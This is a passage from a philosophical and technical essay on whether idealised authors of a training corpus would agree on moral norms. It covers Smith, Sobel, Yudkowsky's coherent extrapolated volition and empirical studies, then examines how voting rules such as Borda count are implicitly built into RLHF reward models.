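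Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) idealises each person separately. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly, choosing effective means, and trying to fit one's desires into a coherent and justifiable whole. Smith claimed that everyone who met these conditions would want the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever they wanted at first. He didn't build the right desires into his definition of rationality, so the claim could turn out to be false.

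Smith argued that fully rational people can agree despite having different tastes, because a person's preferences are part of their circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel points out that this works only for preferences people regard as tastes. Someone who dislikes spinach doesn't mind the thought of eating it if they came to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if they came to enjoy it. Fully rational people would therefore have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share the same ideals.

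Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a third procedure as the goal of a hypothetical, extremely powerful AI system. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. Under the full procedure, people would also have more time and ability to think, be more like the people they wish they were, and have developed in one another's company.

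Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes will agree. He has provisional terms for three problems: *spread*, when nobody can predict what a person would come to want; *muddle*, when the person's wishes contradict themselves; and *distance*, when the person today would find the result hard to understand. The system acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the wishes diverge, it leaves options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

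*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Arbital's later account of the proposal, says that if nearly everyone would still want to avoid being destroyed by a machine that makes paperclips, but people would differ over pizza toppings, the system should stop the machine and not interfere with the toppings. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about the machine, Arbital suggests that someone has probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating. This makes it hard to refute the claim that people's extrapolated wishes partly overlap, because a finding of no agreement would count against the extrapolation method instead.

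### The argument for convergence

The case for agreement among idealised authors has three premises:

1. Moral disagreements rest on false or missing beliefs, poor reasoning or partiality.
2. Idealisation removes all of these.
3. Nothing else sustains moral disagreement.

The third premise is easy to overlook because it sounds similar to the first. But a dispute can have several causes at once, so correcting people's beliefs about deterrence might reduce disagreement over capital punishment without ending it.

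### How much disagreement comes from mistakes

Mistakes explain a good deal of moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) collects explanations that defenders of objective moral truth have offered. Some disagreements may be only apparent. Two societies that disagree about polygamy may be applying the same basic principle to different conditions. Other disputes rest on different beliefs about the facts. Self-interest can make people resist a principle that condemns something they want to do, which may help explain why ethics is more disputed than chemistry. Derek Parfit argued that secular moral reasoning has a short history, so it is too early to conclude that it will never produce agreement.

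Deliberative polls come fairly close to testing this. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts and then take the survey again. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll called America in One Room, in which more than 500 registered American voters discussed five policy issues over a long weekend. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Many of the participants' views moved towards those of the other party. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

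The change suggests that information and conversation can remove a lot of disagreement about policy, at least when people talk face to face. But everyone at the event received both, so the poll can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of wanting to get along with the other participants. It also can't show where opinions would settle after many more weekends. Forty per cent of the Republicans still supported the proposal, and we can't tell from the results whether they had missed something or cared about different things.

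Some disputes have narrowed over a much longer period. Slavery once had many learned defenders and now has hardly any. Smith thought such cases supported convergence, because moral argument's tendency to produce agreement is best explained by people discovering the same truths, ones that are not obvious. Sobel replied that much historical agreement has other explanations. Some of the arguments contained errors of fact or logic. Some speakers persuaded people for reasons unrelated to the quality of their case. Others addressed people who were in no position to object, or who already shared most of their moral vocabulary.

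Supporting Smith's claim would require historical examples of people from radically different cultures coming to agree because they had accurate information and reasoned well. Parfit's point about secular ethics makes such examples harder to find, because if religion held moral reasoning back, past agreement that relied on religious authority is poor evidence of what reasoning alone would achieve.

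### What idealisation changes

A procedure can remove mistakes only if its designer has decided what counts as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think emotion distorts moral judgement, but on some views it helps people judge well. In the case of promises, rejecters may think holders are sentimental, while holders may think rejecters are cold. Firth's procedure makes everyone dispassionate, which would favour the rejecters if the holders' view depends on feeling. As an earlier section explained, we can't tell from behaviour alone which side is biased.

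A philosopher can guarantee agreement by definition. In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) gives the example of one who defines rational people as people who want less suffering, and then concludes that all rational people want less suffering. Smith avoided this trick, but his procedure may then fail to produce agreement. Hubin imagines two people with slightly different views about how steeply income tax should rise. As they learn the relevant facts and make their desires more systematic, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other comes to favour a free market with little government. They disagree more than they did at the start, though neither has made a mistake.

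### Disagreement without mistakes

Richard Brandt looked for a real case of this kind among the Hopi of Arizona. In a study published in 1954, he reported differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he could not trace to different beliefs about nonmoral facts. In his best-known example, Hopi adults saw little wrong with children's rough and usually fatal play with captured birds, but he found no sign that they thought the birds felt less pain. Brandt also objected to Firth that two observers with all the traits on the list might still react differently to the same act. For example, both could know that a bird is in pain but mind it to different degrees.

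The study's weak point is the claim that the two groups agreed about all the relevant facts. Michele Moody-Adams argues that an outsider can't easily establish this, because people may understand the same act in different ways. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias therefore turned to research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on violence among white Americans. Nisbett and Cohen attribute the higher rate of certain kinds of violence in the South to a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses to minor insults. They trace this culture to settlers from herding communities, where a reputation for retaliating discouraged cattle thieves.

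In one field experiment, the psychologists sent hundreds of employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version he had killed a man who provoked him over an affair with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen cars. Southern and western employers replied more sympathetically than northern employers to the killer, but not to the thief. In a laboratory experiment, a stranger bumped into male students and insulted them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners.

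The letters are the better evidence, since a hormone level is not a moral judgement. Employers who received the same version had the same facts about the applicant, so those facts can't explain the regional difference. But their other beliefs may have differed, such as beliefs about what happens to men who let insults pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a further reply, based on David Brink's work, that failing to reflect systematically on one's moral views is itself a shortcoming. Nobody knows whether the difference would survive such reflection, and Doris and Plakias present their conclusion as tentative.

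More generally, on Smith's account, people reason from desires they already have, and careful reasoning may preserve the differences between those desires. Hubin compares someone who wants others to flourish with someone who wants others to suffer, in each case for its own sake. He sees no reason why true beliefs and long deliberation would lead them to want the same thing. Sharon Street makes a similar argument with an imaginary Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and makes no error of fact or logic. In her view, what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with.

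Caligula is a serious problem for Smith, whose claim covers every possible rational being. He is much less of a problem for the single-reasoner model of a corpus, because a consensus norm requires only that the people who wrote the text would agree. Hubin accepts that actual people might converge because they share a human nature or are inclined to reach agreement with those around them, though he regards this as luck, not a product of reason. Convergence by luck would still be enough for someone looking for a shared norm in human writing. Hubin says he is very pessimistic about actual people converging too, but most of his argument concerns the claim about all rational beings.

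In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that the route he took in his book "leads to a dead end" and that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined, though he still thinks morality is objective. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) argues instead from what it is to be an agent. He arrives at two principles that need to be weighed against each other, one similar to a duty-based principle and the other to a principle of producing good results. People who accept the promise principle and people who reject it could presumably both accept these two principles and still disagree about Anna, unless the argument also determines how to weigh them.

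### A shared list of values, but not a shared ranking

The evidence that people share some values is strong. In 2019, Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published a study of ethnographic records from 60 societies around the world. They looked for passages about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's property, and noted whether the people described considered the behaviour good or bad. Those people considered it good in 961 of 962 cases.

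This is much more agreement than we would expect if societies had many unrelated moralities. If it reflects something common to human beings, idealised authors might well keep it. But the study recorded whether societies approve of each kind of behaviour, not what they do when two kinds conflict. Anna must choose between keeping faith with a lender and helping strangers, and people who disagree about her choice may still regard both as good. Sobel calls agreement thin when people describe what they want in very general terms, and he expects that some thin agreement will always be available. For example, everybody wants to avoid mistakes, but that doesn't settle which answers are mistaken.

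Isaiah Berlin thought that conflicts between values often have no single correct solution. Liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, but nobody can have all of them in full, and they can't be measured on a common scale. Two people might recognise every one of these goods, reason perfectly and still choose different combinations. Berlin also thought that not just anything could be a value, and that people can usually understand the aims of other cultures as human aims, even when they don't adopt them. His view therefore implies that idealised authors would share a list of values but not a ranking of them.

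John Rawls made a related argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which lists several "burdens of judgement" that lead reasonable people to different conclusions. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, and moral concepts are vague in hard cases. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, partly because they have lived different lives. Rawls was explaining disagreement among citizens of a free society, not among people who know everything. Perfect knowledge would remove the difficulty of complex evidence, but perhaps not the effects of different lives. A procedure that gave everyone the same experiences might produce agreement, but it would replace the authors with other people rather than just correct their mistakes.

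Professional philosophers may be the closest we have to idealised authors, since they know one another's arguments and have had years to think about them. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers for the 2020 PhilPapers survey. In normative ethics, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which gives duties and rights a weight of their own; 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Philosophers divided in this way would also disagree about the promise principle, because anyone who cares only about the results of each act must reject it.

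The philosophers agreed more about some particular cases. Most (63%) would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one, while 13% would not. Similarly, 75% considered capital punishment impermissible and 18% considered it permissible. People can evidently reach the same verdict from different theories, so their views could overlap considerably even if their theories never converge.

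The survey is evidence that a good education and plenty of argument don't quickly produce agreement on moral theory. It is weaker evidence about whether they would eventually do so, because philosophers have biases and careers to protect. Many of the respondents also had similar training, which may partly explain their agreement about cases.

Lasting disagreement would not show that moral questions have no answers. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, argues that disagreement doesn't undermine even a strong form of moral realism. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends "divergentism", which allows that some moral disagreements can involve no mistake on either side but still rejects relativism. But a moral truth that careful authors would keep disputing is not a consensus norm. If the rejecters are wrong about promises and no amount of idealisation would persuade them,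 the authors still don't share the principle.

### Different procedures, different endpoints

Even a single author may have more than one possible endpoint. Hubin argues that the same desires can often be made systematic in several equally good ways, much as several theories can fit the same observations. Suppose an author believes that people should keep their promises and that they should do as much good as they can, then notices that these beliefs conflict in Anna's case. She can make her beliefs consistent by adding an exception to either one. Her choice may depend on whether she thinks first of a friend who let her down or of a child whom the charity saved.

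If this is right, I(Vₐ) has no definite value until someone specifies the procedure in much more detail, including the order of its steps. To see how much the order can matter, suppose that 60% of authors hold the promise principle and that idealisation has two steps. In one, authors learn facts that lead a third of the principle's holders to reject it. In the other, authors discuss the principle, and half of whichever side is in the minority joins the majority.

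| Order of steps | Holders at the start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, then facts | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| Facts, then discussion | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The authors, facts and style of discussion are the same in both rows, but most authors end up holding the principle in one and rejecting it in the other. People shouldn't change their minds just to join a majority, which may be a reason to leave out the discussion. But people also learn from one another, and Yudkowsky included growing up together for that reason.

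A commenter on the forum post *CEV* raises a similar problem about combining people's wishes. The commenter argues that agreement becomes harder to find the further each person's wishes are extrapolated. They would therefore construct humanity's shared wishes first and then extrapolate those. This could preserve much of the present agreement, along with any error that most people now share.

Designers must also decide whose wishes to include. Arbital recommends including all living people, partly because this boundary is simple and people could agree on it in advance. A comment on the page lists alternatives, such as including everyone who has ever lived or weighting each person by their present influence. A corpus's authors are a different group from any of these, since many are dead, a few wrote a great deal, and most people who have ever lived left no surviving writing.

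The designers may also want to reject some results. Arbital discusses a case in which 90% of people would still be selfish after extrapolation and would permit cruelty to artificial minds. The extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could then veto the result. The system would try again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. Many people would welcome this safeguard, but it builds a moral judgement into the procedure, so any agreement that followed would be less surprising.

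Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He would accept any of them as long as it made the world a good place to live. That attitude may be reasonable for someone choosing a goal for an AI system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which norm a corpus's authors share. If one acceptable procedure leads to accepting the promise principle and another to rejecting it, that question has no single answer.

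The corpus also doesn't establish which idealisation procedure to use. It contains much advice on correcting one's mistakes, such as to follow the evidence, consult one's conscience, listen to one's elders or study scripture. Authors who disagree about promises may well disagree about which advice to follow. A developer could let each author use the method that author would approve of after idealisation, but this is circular until the developer supplies a first method. Yudkowsky says that his own proposal likewise needs a well-defined starting procedure before it can improve itself.

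A developer might instead prompt a base model to continue an essay by a perfectly informed and impartial author. But no such person wrote any of the training text, so the continuation would depend on what ordinary authors imagine such a person would say.

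## What an aggregate means when authors do not share a norm

If authors would still disagree about promises after correcting their mistakes, there is no shared norm on that question to find. A developer can still combine their answers into one, but this creates a norm, and different ways of combining the same answers can create different norms.

The difficulty appears once there are more than two options. Suppose Anna has three:

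- A: repay the loan on the promised day.
- B: ask the lender for another week, so that the charity can use the money first.
- C: let the charity use the money without asking.

The 60% of authors who hold the promise principle rank these A, B, C. The 40% who reject it rank them B, C, A, because they prefer to ask first but would break the promise rather than leave the charity short. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no author makes a mistake.

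### Votes as evidence and votes as preferences

Condorcet would have read these rankings as evidence of what he believed was a correct ranking, which each author sees imperfectly. *Common voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) explains that anyone with a model of the noise can then work out which outcome best accounts for the votes.

In Condorcet's noise model, every author puts each pair of options in the right order with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and makes mistakes about different pairs independently. If a ranking is correct, and it matches the authors' judgments *s* times and conflicts with them *t* times, the votes have probability *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᵗ. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that matches the most judgments. The table shows the share of authors who agree with each ranking about each pair:

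| Ranking | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The remaining rankings put C above B, which no author does, and all of these rankings score 1.2 or less. The most likely ranking is A, B, C.

The economist Kenneth Arrow started from preferences instead. On this reading, people want different things, no ranking is correct, and a good voting rule combines their preferences acceptably. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for producing a collective ranking can always meet three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it does not simply copy one person, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

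The Borda count breaks the last condition. It scores an option by adding up its support against each of the others. A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B gets 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C gets 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. B wins, although 60% of authors prefer A to B. One argument for this result is that nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. But without C on the list, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so adding C changes the winner from A to B even though nobody prefers C to B.

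The evidence reading sometimes favours B, as the preference reading does. Peyton Young, who revived Condorcet's approach in 1988, pointed out that the option most likely to be *best* need not be at the top of the most likely *ranking*. To find the chance that B is best, we add the probabilities of both rankings that start with B. Suppose ten authors vote and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. If each author gets a pair right 60% of the time, A has a 61% chance of being best and B 38%. If they get it right only 52% of the time, B leads by 42% to 39%. When voters are barely better than chance, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best.

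What counts as "barely" depends on the number of authors. With the same 60/40 split, B stops being the best bet at an accuracy of about 55% for ten authors and 50.5% for a hundred, so this qualification matters little for a large corpus. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* adds that Young argued for this part with an example and that his analysis appears flawed, though Procaccia and colleagues later formalised it.

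A bigger problem is that the noise model doesn't fit these authors. If A, B, C were correct, the ranking B, A, C would contain one mistake and B, C, A would contain two, so B, A, C should be the more common of the two, but no author gave it. The formula still returns a most likely ranking because it presupposes a correct one and includes no check that one exists.

### The voting rule inside preference learning

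Developers who train an assistant usually apply a voting rule without deliberately choosing one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to a prompt. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The raters did not write the corpus, but they disagree in ways similar to the people who did.

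The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

exp(û(a)) / [exp(û(a)) + exp(û(b))],

where û is the score. This is the noisy reasoner's formula with two answers, and it has no variable for the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they followed or what mistakes they made. They prove that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count.

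The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the answers by total wins, which is the Borda order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

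In Anna's case, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.30 for B and −1.24 for C. With these scores, the reward model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The prediction is wrong because a single scale of scores can't fit all three comparisons. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same proportions in an example with five people choosing between colours, and finds it counterintuitive that RLHF would favour red when three of the five prefer blue.

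Decisions that seem technical can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores, because they consider the minority's votes noise. The result is a different voting rule that ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A beats both other options, so it now comes first.

The number of near-identical answers also affects the ranking. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of A, and raters choose among the four versions at random. Each version of A then scores 3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.7, while B scores 4 × 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.6, so A overtakes B although nobody has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have many similar alternatives, but the developer must then decide what counts as similar.

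### What comparisons leave out

If the hidden context is only noise, none of this does much harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility when the random part of people's utilities has the same distribution for every answer and is independent across answers. These conditions roughly describe the single-reasoner model without bias.

When people care about different things, the learned score can favour one option even if averages and majorities both favour another. In one example, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c) and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But b beats c 90% of the time, which gives b the highest Borda count and therefore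 the highest learned score.

No fitting method can recover average utility from comparisons in general, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose half of all raters value an answer at 3 and half at −1, and all of them value the alternative at 0. The answer's average is 1, so it is better than the alternative. If the values were 1 and −3, the average would be −1 and the answer would be worse, but half the raters would still choose it.

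Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as representing a "mythical" user whose utilities best explain everyone's choices, and measure how much worse off real users can be when a developer serves this one. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Any method that gets one comparison per person has a distortion of at least about β/2, where β is how reliably each person's choices follow their own utilities. If β is 10, the best achievable average utility is, in the worst case, at least about five times what the method delivers.

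An alternative to RLHF called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion of about β/2. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, which can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the base model. These are worst cases, and they assume that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, which is itself a decision about how to weigh people against one another.

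Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify which types of rater exist and how common each is. For the same reason, two answers from each author distinguished between the explanations of the 59%.

### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model learn a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities. The developer can treat a wide distribution as a sign that hidden context affects the answer.

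They tested the idea on a public collection of comparisons in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A reward model doesn't see which instruction a rater followed, so the instruction is hidden context. They first trained three ordinary reward models, then tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer:

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
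|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The new method detected the mixture. In the ten-value version, when all the raters had followed the same instruction, the answer itself explained 63% or 53% of the variation in utility, depending on the instruction. In the combined data, it explained only 41%. The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its utility distribution, which penalises answers that score badly by either standard. With this change, the model preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of the prompts and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness.

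The hidden context in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original data, the two groups of raters had seen different kinds of prompt, so the reward model could infer the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite standard. When both used the same standard, its labels agreed with the human ones 63% of the time, which the researchers say is similar to the agreement between people.

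A wide distribution doesn't show whether the raters are careless or divided. Because the method learns a separate distribution for each answer, it could learn that opinions vary about both A and C, but not that the people who like A best like C least. Judging answers by their worst scores is another voting rule, which gives great weight to whoever objects most strongly.

### Majorities that contradict one another

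So far the authors have ranked options. They also make claims that are logically connected, and majorities on connected claims can be inconsistent. Let P be the claim that a promise binds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, and Q the claim that what Anna told the lender was a promise. Three authors answer as follows:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
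| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every author is consistent, one majority can accept P, another can accept Q and a third can reject "P and Q". No author holds all three views, because together they are contradictory. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They had proved two years earlier that no procedure, including majority voting, can accept every possible combination of consistent authors, treat all authors equally, treat all claims alike and always return a consistent set of judgments.

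The two models of a corpus suggest different responses. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each author has a two-thirds chance of being right about each, independently. Only 4/9 of authors will then accept both claims, so we should expect most of them to reject the true conclusion. The remedy is to trust the majorities on P and Q and derive the conclusion from them. But if the authors differ in values or standards, deriving the conclusion just gives the first author's position, which the other two reject after careful thought.

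The same dilemma can arise with a language model. If a developer asks about each claim in a separate prompt and takes the most likely answer, a model that has learned these authors perfectly will give the same contradictory answers as the majority. Asking about all the claims in one document restores consistency, because the model conditions on its earlier answers, but the order of the questions can then matter. Suppose 30% of authors are like the first one, 36% like the second and 34% like the third. If the developer asks about P first, the model accepts P and rejects Q, because the second type is more common than the first among authors who accept P. If the developer asks about Q first, the model accepts Q and rejects P.

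### Choosing a rule and defending it

A developer whose system has to give everyone the same answer can choose an aggregation rule openly. People can then object to the rule, which is difficult when it is a side effect of fitting a reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) takes this approach. It learns several basic reward functions, represents each rater as a mixture of them, and then applies an explicit voting rule.

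*Jackpot!* argues for maximal lotteries, the rule that Nash learning approximates. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing each option, such that no other set would win more than half the time in a head-to-head vote. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so for Anna it picks A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it divides the probability among the three. Maximal lotteries respect majorities and don't reward exact duplicates. But in Anna's case, the 40% who rank A last get their last choice, whereas the Borda count gives them their first choice and the majority its second.

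Other rules weigh people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. A rule that adds utilities ranks the two options equally, while one that multiplies them ranks the first option higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Favouring compromise is not a decisive reason to use the Borda count, either. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which a compromise option does not come first on any question but has the highest overall utility, and it still loses the Borda count by 3 points to 4.

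The main objection is that people who disagree about promises may disagree about which rule to use for the same reasons. Someone who thinks only the total good matters has a reason to add up utilities, while someone who thinks promises bind may deny that other people's preferences can release Anna from hers. Participants can also manipulate a rule once they know it. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, the Borda scores would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A, their first choice, would win.

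### Keeping several answer keys

A developer can also keep the authors separate. The models with several answer keys described in an earlier section can identify groups whose members share a standard. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train a separate reward model for each group. The assistant can then present several answers side by side, use the one that suits the person asking, or pick a group at random in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly looks for an alternative in which each group's influence is proportional to its size.

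Reporting the disagreement preserves what careful minorities think, and for many questions it is enough. If someone wants to know what people believe about promises, the accurate answer is that they disagree, along with the reasons on each side. Reporting the disagreement also suits private matters, where one person's answer need not bind another.

The lender also has a stake in Anna's loan. An assistant that advises Anna by the rejecters' key and the lender by the holders' key will help bring them into conflict. Choosing whose key applies is the original problem again, and picking one at random would treat two borrowers in identical positions differently. Separate keys can also preserve errors, since a group that shares a false belief gets a key that includes it. Halpern and colleagues report concern that personalised systems may reinforce what users already think.

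### Keeping to what everyone accepts

The most cautious course is to limit the norm to points all parties agree on. In the example, every author prefers B to C, so the assistant could advise Anna not to use the money without asking the lender. Nobody has to give up a considered view, and the advice would be the same if the 60/40 split between authors were reversed. Yudkowsky's proposal to act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree has a similar appeal. People may also find more common ground by talking, and Halpern and colleagues mention several projects that use AI systems to help groups draft statements their members can accept.

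However, a trained reward model may not preserve even unanimous agreement. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. The usual ways of fitting such a model can give one answer a higher score even though every rater prefers the other. Each weight affects many comparisons, so the best overall fit can get a unanimous comparison wrong. A developer who relies on common ground would have to check that the trained model preserves it.

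Unanimity is also easily lost in a large population. If one author in a million prefers C to B, the only point of agreement is gone, so in practice the developer must set a threshold and decide whose dissent counts. The point of agreement also doesn't settle whether Anna should repay on the day or ask for another week. She still has to do one or the other, and if the assistant declines to advise her, the outcome will depend on habit, the terms of the loan or which of the two people is more insistent.
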